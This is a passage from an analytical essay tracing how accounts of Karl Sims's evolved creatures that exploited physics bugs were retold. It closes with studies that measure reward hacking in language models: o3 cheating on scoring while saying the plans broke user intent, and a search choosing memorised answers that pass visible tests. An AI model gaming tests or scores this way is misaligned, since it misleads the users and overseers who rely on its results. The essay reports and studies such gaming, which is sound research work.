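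Box surfing is therefore closest to a physics exploit, though it differs from Sims's twitching swimmers because it came from how the designers let agents move, not from an error accumulating in MuJoCo. Agents could push themselves along without pushing against anything. The designers could have removed the exploit by allowing the force only when an agent was touching the ground.

In this case the hiders responded before the programmers did, learning to lock all the boxes in advance so that the seekers had none to ride. The defence was incomplete. A single hider or a team of two often ran out of time, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered the defence. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

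Hiders exploited a clearer fault in the physics when they pushed a ramp through a wall. Building shelters and using ramps only surprised people, and were the sort of behaviour the researchers hoped to see.

### Exploit rates with and without an opponent

None of these studies compares how often exploits appear with and without an opponent. Comparing one study with another helps little, because they also differ in engine, body, time step, learning method and how much work went into stabilising the physics. The researchers also usually describe the exploits they noticed without saying how many runs had them.

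Miconi and Channon's work comes closest to isolating the effect of an opponent on physics exploits, because it used the same system, time step and engine settings for walking and for the cube contest. Miconi saw no troublesome physics exploits in either task after tuning the engine. This suggests that the settings mattered more than whether there was an opponent. The work can't show whether an opponent makes such exploits more or less likely, because there were none to compare.

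Baker and colleagues compared competition with a method that rewards agents for exploring and needs no opponent. They looked at which skills the agents learned, such as moving objects and finding their way around, but not at exploits.

A direct test would need a simulator with a known fault, such as contacts that sometimes add energy. Researchers could evolve creatures to reach the cube alone in one set of runs and against an opponent in another, with the same bodies and the same number of simulated seconds. They could then replay the best creatures with accurate physics and count the runs in which at least one no longer worked.

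Testing whether an opponent changes how often a fault decides a run would take more runs than these experiments used. If the fault decided 30 percent of runs without an opponent and 10 percent of runs with one, researchers would need about 60 runs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Chaumont and colleagues averaged their throwing results over 17 runs. Miconi and Channon reported 15 runs for walking and 12 with each algorithm for the cube, and Baker and colleagues plotted three runs.

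## How the story changed in retelling

In some retellings, tall creatures won the cube contest by falling onto the cube. Sims's contest paper mentions some creatures that reached out while falling forward and landed on the cube, but it doesn't say that they were tall or that falling won them matches. Hayles, who taught English at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave an early version of the fuller story in a 1999 essay about Sims's videotape and his two papers.

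### Falling on the cube

Hayles writes that some of the competitors became very tall and took control of the cube "by simply falling over on it" while their opponents were still on the way. She cites page 29 of the contest paper, where Sims describes the slanted plane and names the strategy it helps prevent, but doesn't say that any creature had used that strategy. Seven pages later, he describes creatures that got to the cube by reaching out as they fell. Hayles may have had them in mind, but they evolved with the plane in place, so they don't explain why Sims introduced it.

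Hayles gets the effect of Sims's response roughly right but the method wrong. She says he used a formula to set a creature's starting point from its height. His program instead pushed each body under the plane until the two touched, so the body's shape mattered as well as its height. If the plane rose at 45 degrees, a wedge-shaped creature that rose at the same angle from front to back would have started as close to the cube as a flat one, while a column of the same height as the wedge would have started further back by its full height.

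In the next paragraph, Hayles says Sims "put a limit on how tall the creatures can get". Sims describes no such limit. His program did reject creatures with too many blocks and keep mutated numbers within legal bounds, which may have capped size indirectly, but he doesn't connect either rule with falling. A height limit would also have worked differently from the plane, because a creature that starts further back can still evolve to be tall if height helps it in another way, such as pinning an opponent.

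The wording suggests that Hayles relied on Sims's written account and mistook a precaution for a response to something that had happened. "Simply falling over" is Sims's phrase, and she introduces the example with his word "inelegant". A rule that "helps prevent" something sounds like a reaction to it. Her description of the videotape also supports this reading. The cube competitors she saw jostled, shoved, encircled the cube and knocked it out of reach, and she mentions none that toppled onto it.

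She could also have heard about toppling in the contest from Nicholas Gessler. Sims gave him the tape, which he let her watch, and she writes that after years of discussion she no longer knew which of her ideas had started as Gessler's. If Sims told Gessler about toppling in the contest, her claim would be second-hand and cite the wrong source. Nothing in the essay suggests he did, and Sims, in a later account with Lehman and colleagues, places the toppling in the walking runs.

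Hayles probably did not read a draft that said more. She lists the contest paper as an unpublished manuscript, but her page numbers match the published proceedings. She quotes Sims on limits that apply when human understanding and design "is important", where the printed text has "is required". The difference could be a copying error or come from an earlier draft, but it does not concern the cube.

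### Hitting themselves with paddles

Hayles also describes creatures that exploited a bug in the simulator's treatment of momentum by growing paddle-like appendages and hitting themselves with them to move. She follows this with Sims's general warning about energy leaks, from page 18 of the SIGGRAPH paper. Sims doesn't mention paddles or any particular creature on that page, so the details must have come from outside the two papers.

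Witham's 1997 mailing-list post also describes a gain in momentum and body parts that strike each other. Hayles may have heard the story from Gessler, who could have heard it from Sims, or one of them may have seen it on film. The tape she names is *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, which Sims lists separately from his outtakes. She could have added the paddles herself, since many of the published swimmers paddle.

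Lehman and colleagues describe creatures that knocked the corners of two body parts together and shot into the air. The creatures Hayles describes moved along instead, but the same bug could have produced both behaviours. Suppose a 10-kilogram creature consists of a 9-kilogram body and a 1-kilogram paddle. When the two collide, they should gain equal momentum in opposite directions. If faulty code gives the body 10 units and the paddle only 9, the whole creature gains a tenth of a metre per second with each hit. Repeated hits would drive it through water or across the ground. A much larger error, directed upwards, would throw it into the air.

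The two accounts therefore probably describe the same bug or closely related ones. That makes the paddles story moderately good evidence that self-hitting creatures existed before 1999, but poor evidence of what they looked like or which task they evolved for. Hayles never places the paddles in a cube match. She says only that the creatures appeared "in some runs", and she discusses the competitions in a separate sentence.

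Gessler's essay also describes a creature that seemed to check the positions of the cube and its opponent once, at the start, and then ignore them. The footage isn't enough to establish that it checked, because the cube always started in the same direction from its body, so a creature that never sensed either would have moved in the same way. Sims describes only the visible behavior, that most creatures acted much the same whatever their opponents did.

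### What Hayles used the story to argue

Hayles argues that a full account of a simulation has to include the designer and the viewer as well as the programs, the computer and the pictures on the screen. The cheating stories are part of her case for including the designer.

She says the fitness function already contains the designer's intentions, but only implicitly. They become explicit when the designer intervenes to encourage results he finds interesting and exclude ones he finds inelegant. Sims's preference, not the simulated physics, makes falling onto the cube worse than crawling towards it. Once he writes that preference into the starting rules, every later creature evolves under it.

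She combines this with a principle from the researcher Michael Dyer, that when a system's intelligence is spread over many parts and one part is simple, another has to make up for it. Sims's creatures are simple, so their environment has to supply the pressures that make them develop, and when it doesn't, the designer adds more. Her example is the supposed height limit. She doesn't conclude that the designer has to be cleverer than his creatures, since he is counting on them to find solutions he hasn't thought of.

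People who watch the tape cheer for the winners and urge on the losers, even when they know they are watching a program. Hayles thinks this response is in a sense correct. The creatures are clumps of blocks with no motives, but Sims has motives, and he chose the goals, the survivors and the animations in a way that invites viewers to see a struggle. She also thinks that if simple programs can look purposeful, human purposes begin to look like the output of programs.

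Most of Hayles's argument holds despite the error about the cube. A precaution shows a designer's taste as clearly as a correction does, and Sims called the strategy inelegant whether or not he had seen it. Only her claim of a feedback loop, in which the creatures' behaviour changes the designer's rules and the new rules change the creatures, needs a real event. The walking runs provide one, because creatures toppled there and Sims added relaxation to stop them. Hayles could have reached the same conclusion using the walkers as her example.

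### A half-remembered version on LessWrong

In July 2015 Stuart Armstrong posted *Examples of AI's behaving badly* on LessWrong, including the case of a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. A commenter added Sims's creatures and correctly quoted the SIGGRAPH paper, in which Sims says it can be necessary to stop creatures "generating high velocities by simply falling over". The commenter then recalled a story that in the first version of the software the winners had grown very tall and "simply fell over towards the target".

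This recollection was nearly right. Three years later, Lehman and colleagues confirmed that Sims's early attempts to evolve walking had produced tall creatures that scored well by falling. The recollection was wrong only about the target, because the walking score measured speed over the ground in any direction.

The "target" in the story seems more likely to have come from the cube than from the light-following runs, although those runs did have a target. Sims averaged a creature's speed towards the light over several trials with the light in different places. If the light were placed at four evenly spaced positions around a column that always fell the same way, the column would approach one position, move away from the opposite one at the same speed, and make no progress towards the other two, for an average of zero.

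Someone replied "Yes" and supported the story with a long quotation from Hayles that included the paddles, the fall onto the cube, the starting formula and, after an ellipsis, the height limit. The reply used a mostly inaccurate account of the cube contest to support a mostly accurate memory of the walking runs. Page numbers made the quotation look well documented, but no one in the thread reported looking them up.

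Commenters checked other stories in the same thread more carefully. One was the well-known tale of a neural network that was supposed to recognise tanks but learned to recognise the weather. A commenter asked for a proper source, and another found a video in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blames a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Another commenter looked into a claim that an AI in the game *Elite Dangerous* had invented super-weapons, and found a post by one of the game's programmers. The cause was a networking bug, and there was no sign that anything had learned to exploit it. Both commenters relied on someone with direct knowledge. Nobody could have checked the story of Sims's creatures in quite the same way in 2015, because his detailed account didn't exist yet, but the contest paper would have been enough to correct the claim about the cube.

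### Krakovna's list

Krakovna (2018) published *Specification gaming examples in AI* on 2 April 2018. She combined several existing lists of such cases into one and kept it open to new submissions. She was looking for clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. By April 2020 the collection had around 60 examples (DeepMind, 2020).

Three of the entries concern Sims. A later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, preserves their wording:

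- **Falling:** creatures bred for speed "grow really tall and generate high velocities by falling over".
- **Clapping:** creatures get free energy from a collision detection bug "by clapping body parts together".
- **Twitching:** creatures twitch, which builds up errors in the simulator and lets them travel at unrealistic speeds.

None of these entries mentions a cube or an opponent, so Krakovna's list keeps the single-creature runs separate from the contest. The twitching entry leaves out that the creatures were swimming, and the clapping entry leaves out that they were supposed to jump. Another version of the list gives the intended goal for the clapping entry as maximum jumping height.

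The paper cited in these entries only partly supports them. Each entry gives "Sims, 1994" as its author and links to the SIGGRAPH paper as its original source, but under the title of the video. In that paper, Sims discusses creatures that gain speed by falling over, but he doesn't say that they were tall or state outright that they evolved. He doesn't describe clapping or a twitching swimmer, and the only support for those entries is his general warning about bugs.

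The details come from Lehman and colleagues, whom the list credits in a separate column. Readers can use that credit to trace the stories to their source, but anyone who overlooks it will think Sims published in 1994 what he described 24 years later. Lehman and colleagues may have added to the confusion by citing earlier work for the experiments as a whole, without saying which details Sims was reporting for the first time.

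The list also credits Armstrong's 2015 thread, but for an entry about Eurisko, a 1980s program in which one rule took credit for valuable concepts that other rules had found. So whoever compiled the entries had access to the thread but still based the Sims entries on the 2018 accounts, which may be why the list never included the story about the cube.

### Retellings for a wider audience

The word "clapping" probably came from Janelle Shane, whom the list credits alongside Lehman and colleagues. Eleven days after Krakovna's post, she retold many of the same cases in *When algorithms surprise us* (2018) on AI Weirdness. Under the heading "Clap to fly", she describes jumping robots that shot upwards whenever they crashed two of their body parts together. Lehman and colleagues say the creatures had to bring two corners together in a certain way. Shane's version is looser, but it describes the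 task and the kind of bug correctly.

Her account of the swimmers has a more serious error. She attributes their extra energy to small rounding errors, which arise because a computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits. Lehman and colleagues attribute it to the Euler method, which would create energy even if the computer stored every number exactly. For a frictionless spring that swings 1.6 times per second, with steps of a thirtieth of a second, the method adds 11 percent to the energy at every step. Rounding a number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic changes it by at most about 0.000006 percent. A programmer who believed the rounding explanation might store more digits, but the creatures would still gain energy by twitching.

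Armstrong returned to the subject in *The many ways AIs behave badly*, after the collection by Lehman and colleagues appeared. He correctly describes twitching as a way to accumulate errors in a physics simulator, and an edit at the top of the post directs readers to Krakovna's list.

Press coverage of the list shortened the entries further. In November 2018, Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* described an algorithm that was meant to produce fast creatures but produced very tall ones that fell over. Boing Boing reprinted the twitching entry word for word. Both accounts omit Sims's name, the year, and how he fixed the problem, but they are more accurate than Hayles's version of the cube contest because their writers added nothing.

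### How Wikipedia joined two experiments

As of October 2026, Wikipedia's article "Reward hacking" includes a version of the story that matches none of Sims's experiments. In this version, he used a fitness function to encourage creatures to walk or crawl to a target, but tall, rigid creatures evolved instead and "reached the target by falling over", and the remedy was to make taller creatures start farther away.

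The retold story combines tall, rigid bodies from the walking runs with starting distances from the cube contest. It makes sense only because it includes a target. In the walking runs, changing the starting position would have made no difference, because a falling column covers the same distance wherever it begins. Sims had to remove the energy stored in the starting pose, and he did so through relaxation.

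The editors give two references. The first is the journal version of the collection by Lehman and colleagues. It supports the tall, rigid creatures and the falling, but contains neither the target nor the starting distances. The second is Hayles's essay, under its journal title, "Simulating Narratives". She describes creatures that had to start further back because of their height, but she places them in the competitions and says that they fell onto a cube. Neither reference supports the claim that Sims used the starting rule to fix a walking task. The editors do not cite the contest paper, which would have settled the matter.

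Wikipedia's editors could have got the idea of a target from the LessWrong comment, which has a similar phrase and appears near the same quotation from Hayles. They could also have simplified "cube" to "target" themselves. Or the idea could have come from a different experiment in Krakovna's list, in which an agent that could alter its own body grew extremely long legs, fell forward and reached its goal. That 2018 case, which the list credits to Ha, is close to the editors' description but did not involve evolved creatures from 1994. The similarities don't establish which of these explanations, if any, is correct.

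### Which changes matter

The table compares the retellings with Sims's papers and the 2018 account.

| Version | Task | Exploit | Fix | Source given | Match with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayles, 1999 | Cube contest | Tall creatures fall onto the cube | Starting distance, then a height limit | Contest paper, page 29 | The starting rule is real, and some creatures did reach out while falling onto the cube; the paper reports no wins by simply falling and no height limit |
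| Hayles, 1999 | Movement in general | Creatures hit themselves with paddles | None | SIGGRAPH paper, page 18 | The paper has only a general warning; similar to the jumpers in the 2018 account |
| LessWrong comment, 2015 | Movement towards a target | Tall creatures fall over | None | SIGGRAPH paper and memory; a reply adds Hayles | Right except for the target |
| Krakovna's list, from 2018 | Speed; other tasks missing | Falling, clapping, twitching | None | Sims, 1994, with credit to the 2018 account | Matches the 2018 account; most details are missing from the 1994 paper |
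| AI Weirdness, 2018 | Travelling fast, swimming, jumping | Falling, twitching, clapping | None | The 2018 account | Right except for the rounding errors |
| Hackaday, 2018 | Fast movement | Tall creatures fall over | None | Krakovna's list | Right but brief |
| Boing Boing | None | Twitching | None | Krakovna's list | Right but without the task |
| Wikipedia, 2026 | Walking or crawling to a target | Tall, rigid creatures fall over | Starting distance | The 2018 account and Hayles | Combines two experiments |

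Many of the changes shorten the story harmlessly. A reader who has never heard of Sims or of relaxation can still learn from Hackaday that creatures bred for speed fell over instead of running. "Clapping" leaves out the detail about corners, which would matter mainly to someone trying to reproduce the bug. Even Hayles's "formula" does little harm on its own, because it conveys that height brought a disadvantage.

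Changing the task is more serious. The walkers are evidence that a fixed score for speed can reward falling. If creatures had won the cube just by falling on it, that would be evidence that the same trick could work against an opponent evolving to beat it. The contest paper reports creatures that reached out as they fell onto the cube, but no wins by falling alone. It also doesn't compare matches with and without the slanted plane, so it gives no evidence that the plane worked as a fix.

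The SIGGRAPH paper shows that Sims took precautions against falling in 1994, but the evidence for the twitching swimmers comes from what he and his co-authors wrote in 2018. Krakovna describes the exploits accurately, but her citations don't make this difference in dates clear. Readers who used her "original source" column to check whether Sims recorded the twitching at the time would get the wrong answer.

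Repetition also makes the cube story look better supported than it is. Hayles, the LessWrong reply and Wikipedia count as one source for the claim that Sims moved tall creatures back because they had been falling on the cube, since the reply quotes Hayles and Wikipedia's editors cite her for the starting distances. Hayles cites page 29 of the contest paper, but that page doesn't contain the claim.

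## What a collected anecdote can show about optimisation

Sims's accounts of toppling, twitching and self-hitting creatures are probably accurate, but using them as evidence about search in general takes further argument. Sims himself generalised in 1994, writing that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit a simulator's bugs. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. The cube contest also raises the question of whether having an opponent makes exploits more or less common.

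### How Lehman and colleagues gathered the stories

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for digital evolution, a field in which researchers run evolution inside computers. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone responsible for a chosen submission became a co-author.

A story could enter the collection only if something unexpected happened in a run and someone noticed it. That person had to remember it, sometimes for decades, then see the call and write the story up. The organisers then had to pick it. Nobody had a reason to submit a run in which the creatures simply learned to walk.

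This makes it impossible to calculate a rate from the collection. If each submission came from a different project, 30 percent of projects would have produced a story worth sending in a field of 300, but only 0.3 percent in a field of 30,000. The published collection would look the same in either case.

The filters also keep some exploits out of the collection. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish their final successful experiments as if they had run no others, and that stories are lost when people retire. A programmer who never noticed an exploit could not have reported it to a mailing list. The true rate of exploits could therefore be much higher or much lower than a reader of the collection would guess.

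The count of 32 also includes stories that are not about exploits. Besides the flawed fitness functions and software bugs, the collection has a group of solutions that were better than the researchers expected and another of results that resemble biology. These last two groups make up more than half of the headed stories. One of the few stories that report how often a result occurred is not about an exploit. In about half of the repeated populations, digital organisms evolved the ability to tell whether two numbers are equal.

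### What one case can prove

The natural reply is that one toppling creature is enough to refute the belief that selecting for speed over the ground must produce something that walks, however rarely such creatures evolve. Designers can also act on a single case. Lehman and colleagues advise them to look for ways their own set-up could be exploited, and to watch the evolved behaviour regularly instead of trusting the score.

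An anecdote can't show that search finds every gap between score and intention. To test that claim, someone would have to list the gaps beforehand and check how many evolution used. Sims's contest gives some reason to doubt it. His formula lets a creature win without getting near the cube, but he describes no creature that won this way. His published simulator still let colliding blocks overlap slightly, and he reports no creature that benefited from this.

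Perhaps he missed such cases or left them out, or perhaps evolution never reached them. A gap is useful to an evolving population only if mutations lead to it, the intermediate creatures score well enough to survive, and the result beats whatever else the population has found by then. A simulator error that adds a thousandth to a creature's speed may never matter. The word "inevitably" is therefore reasonable only for large errors that are easy to reach.

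Lehman and colleagues also write that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". This judgement about frequency deserves more weight than the number of stories in the collection, because experienced researchers have also seen the uneventful runs.

However, the claim only compares mismatches with other kinds of surprise, so it doesn't establish how common they are among all projects. Suppose mismatches account for 60 percent of surprising projects. They would affect 48 percent of all projects if 80 percent were surprising, but only 0.6 percent if 1 percent were. Lehman and colleagues leave this question to future work and suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised.

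### Creativity, a bad specification or a bug

Lehman and colleagues read the exploits as evidence that evolution is creative. They use a standard definition of creativity as producing something original and effective. A somersaulting tower arguably qualifies, since Sims had not hoped for one and it scored well.

The anecdotes also show that the same kind of search produces welcome surprises. In one project, researchers evolved gaits for a six-legged robot, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

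In this reading, the word "effective" fits the elbow walker better than the twitching swimmers. The elbow walker did walk, at least in simulation, but the swimmers were fast only because the simulator computed motion wrongly. It is fair to the search to call both results creative, since it was working from the score in each case, but a creative result isn't necessarily a useful one.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the algorithm. They write that gaming is even a good sign for someone who develops algorithms, because the program has found a new way to meet the specification. The toppling creatures fit this account well, since Sims selected for speed and they were fast.

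A weakness of this account is that anyone who dislikes a result can then say the specification was wrong. Krakovna and colleagues name some common causes, such as awarding points for intermediate steps, but knowing them would not clearly have helped anyone spot the problem with Sims's walking score in advance. They concede that many false assumptions are about details that never occurred to the designer.

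A more modest reading is that Sims was debugging. Large programs have bugs, and a search that tries thousands of strange movements is a good way to find them. Robert Feldt had a similar experience in 1997, when he evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The evolved programs applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentle braking. His work helped start a field in which engineers deliberately use search to test software.

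On this reading, the story ends when the programmer fixes the bug. That is roughly what happened to Sims, and there is no report that the exploits came back.

Charles Ofria had more trouble. He wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his program tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

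William Punch and a group of physicists were searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom in the same place. The physicists corrected their model, but its next solution violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

The debugging reading, which treats exploits as ordinary bugs, fits Sims's own system best. His exploits were also unusually easy to catch, since anyone watching a ten-second animation can see that a tower has fallen over. The disagreement is mainly about later projects. If exploits are ordinary bugs, a patient programmer should eventually fix them all. Krakovna and colleagues expect exploits to keep appearing, because harder tasks involve more assumptions and better algorithms find more of the false ones.

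### Does stronger search find more exploits?

The 1994 papers can't show whether stronger searches produce more exploits, because Sims did not compare weaker and stronger searches on the same task and count the exploits. That leaves an argument from probability, which can support either answer.

A typical contest run produced roughly 24,000 creatures, with about 240 new ones in each of 100 generations. Suppose an exploit turns up once in every 100,000 creatures. One run then has a 21 percent chance of finding it, and a run ten times as large has a 91 percent chance. This calculation treats each creature as an independent draw, although real mutations build on earlier ones.

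A larger search is also more likely to find the intended behaviour, so the outcome depends on whether that behaviour or the exploit scores higher. Toppling is easy to find, but its score is limited. A 10-unit column that falls flat and stays there loses to any creature that walks more than 5 units. If every run found a toppler but only one creature in 100,000 was a good walker, most small runs would end with topplers and most large ones with walkers.

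Twitching might work the other way round. If ordinary paddling is easy to find, and a twitch that exploits the simulator's errors is much faster but rare, small runs would mostly end with creatures that paddle.

| Assumption | Runs of 24,000 creatures that end with the exploit | Runs of 240,000 creatures that end with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit always found; rare honest solution scores higher | 79% | 9% |
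| Honest solution always found; rare exploit scores higher | 21% | 91% |

Some of the evidence fits the first row. Sims's first attempts to evolve walking produced toppling, and Taylor and Massey's populations often got stuck with swimmers that gave one thrust and coasted. Lehman and colleagues say that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, which suggests that a weak search tends to find crude exploits.

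Krakovna and colleagues discuss intricate exploits, which belong in the second row. Both could be right. Placing Sims's swimmers and jumpers requires knowing how many generations the twitch and the collision trick took to evolve, which Lehman and colleagues don't report.

### What is left to game in a contest

Tom Ray saw the cube contest as a different kind of experiment from the rest of Sims's work, and in *Karl Sims -- Virtual Creatures* (1996) he calls it a "loosening of the fitness function". When Sims bred creatures for swimming speed, he decided in advance what would count as success. In the contest, the opponent's body was "an evolving part of the fitness landscape", so Sims had not specified a large component of the fitness function. Ray concludes that the contest involved a good deal of natural selection, and his 1997 version adds that this gave evolution more room for creativity.

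Under the scoring formula, a creature can do the same thing in two matches and score very differently if its opponents end up at different distances from the cube. Sims wrote the formula, but he didn't specify which behaviour would earn a high score, and that behaviour changed as the opponents evolved.

If nobody designed so much of the fitness function, there may seem to have been little left to game. A creature that exploits its rival's slow left arm doesn't violate anyone's intention, just as a hawk doesn't cheat by catching a slow mouse. Ray's view therefore helps explain why opponent exploits fit the idea of specification gaming so badly.

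The opponents changed, but the distance rule, the single measurement at the end, the starting zone and the simulated physics stayed fixed. Sims chose each of these for a reason, and a creature could satisfy the rule while defeating that reason. Falling onto the cube would have been such an exploit in any generation. "Loosening" is a slightly misleading word for this kind of contest, because the rule was as exact as any of the single-creature scores and only the connection between a given behaviour and its score became looser.

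An opponent could make exploits of the fixed rules less common by punishing them. A tower that has fallen over can't follow a cube that its rival carries away, but in a run that selects for walking, nothing penalises a creature for being helpless on the ground. This happened in the hide-and-seek experiment, where the hiders learned to lock the boxes that seekers had been riding.

Competition could also entrench an exploit. Suppose both species evolve to use a collision bug that throws them onto the cube, and both creatures finish 1 unit from its centre, so each scores 1. A mutant that crawls instead and gets only to within 3 units scores 0.5 against an opponent that uses the bug, so selection favours keeping the exploit in both species.

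Such a bug would also be hard to spot from the scores, so Sims would have had to notice it by watching the contests. No contest score can exceed 2, and two species that share a bug may appear evenly matched. A swimmer that exploits bad physics, by contrast, can reach a speed that looks impossible on a graph.

The 1994 work gives no way to weigh these effects against each other, because Sims never ran the same task both with and without an opponent. Ray's claim about greater creativity has the same problem. The contest produced a wide variety of behaviour, but so did the single-creature runs, as Ray stresses.

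### Measured rates since 2025

Researchers have recently begun to measure how often AI models exploit such gaps, usually under the name reward hacking. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests leading models, found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 did so in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set, where it could see the whole scoring function. METR (2026) later detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models the same tasks and found exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 percent; closing off the shortcuts cut the rate by 87.7 percent. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, varied the amount of search on fixed programming tasks and measured the gap between scores on visible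 and hidden tests. More capable models had smaller gaps, but extra search did not reliably close them, and the largest gaps often grew. In one run, the search found a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests, but then selected a table of memorised answers that passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

These measurements are now better evidence than the Sims case of how often exploits occur and what changes the rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of testing methods, asks researchers to report the number of independent runs, what the model could see of the scoring, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. Only the last of these is clear from Sims's story. The newer studies also examine models that can describe what their users want. When METR asked o3 whether one of its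 cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, whereas Sims's creatures had no representation of his intentions. The measured rates still depend heavily on the task. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), where researchers planted shortcuts, 57.1 percent of runs counted as reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models exploit gaps in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they do so more often.
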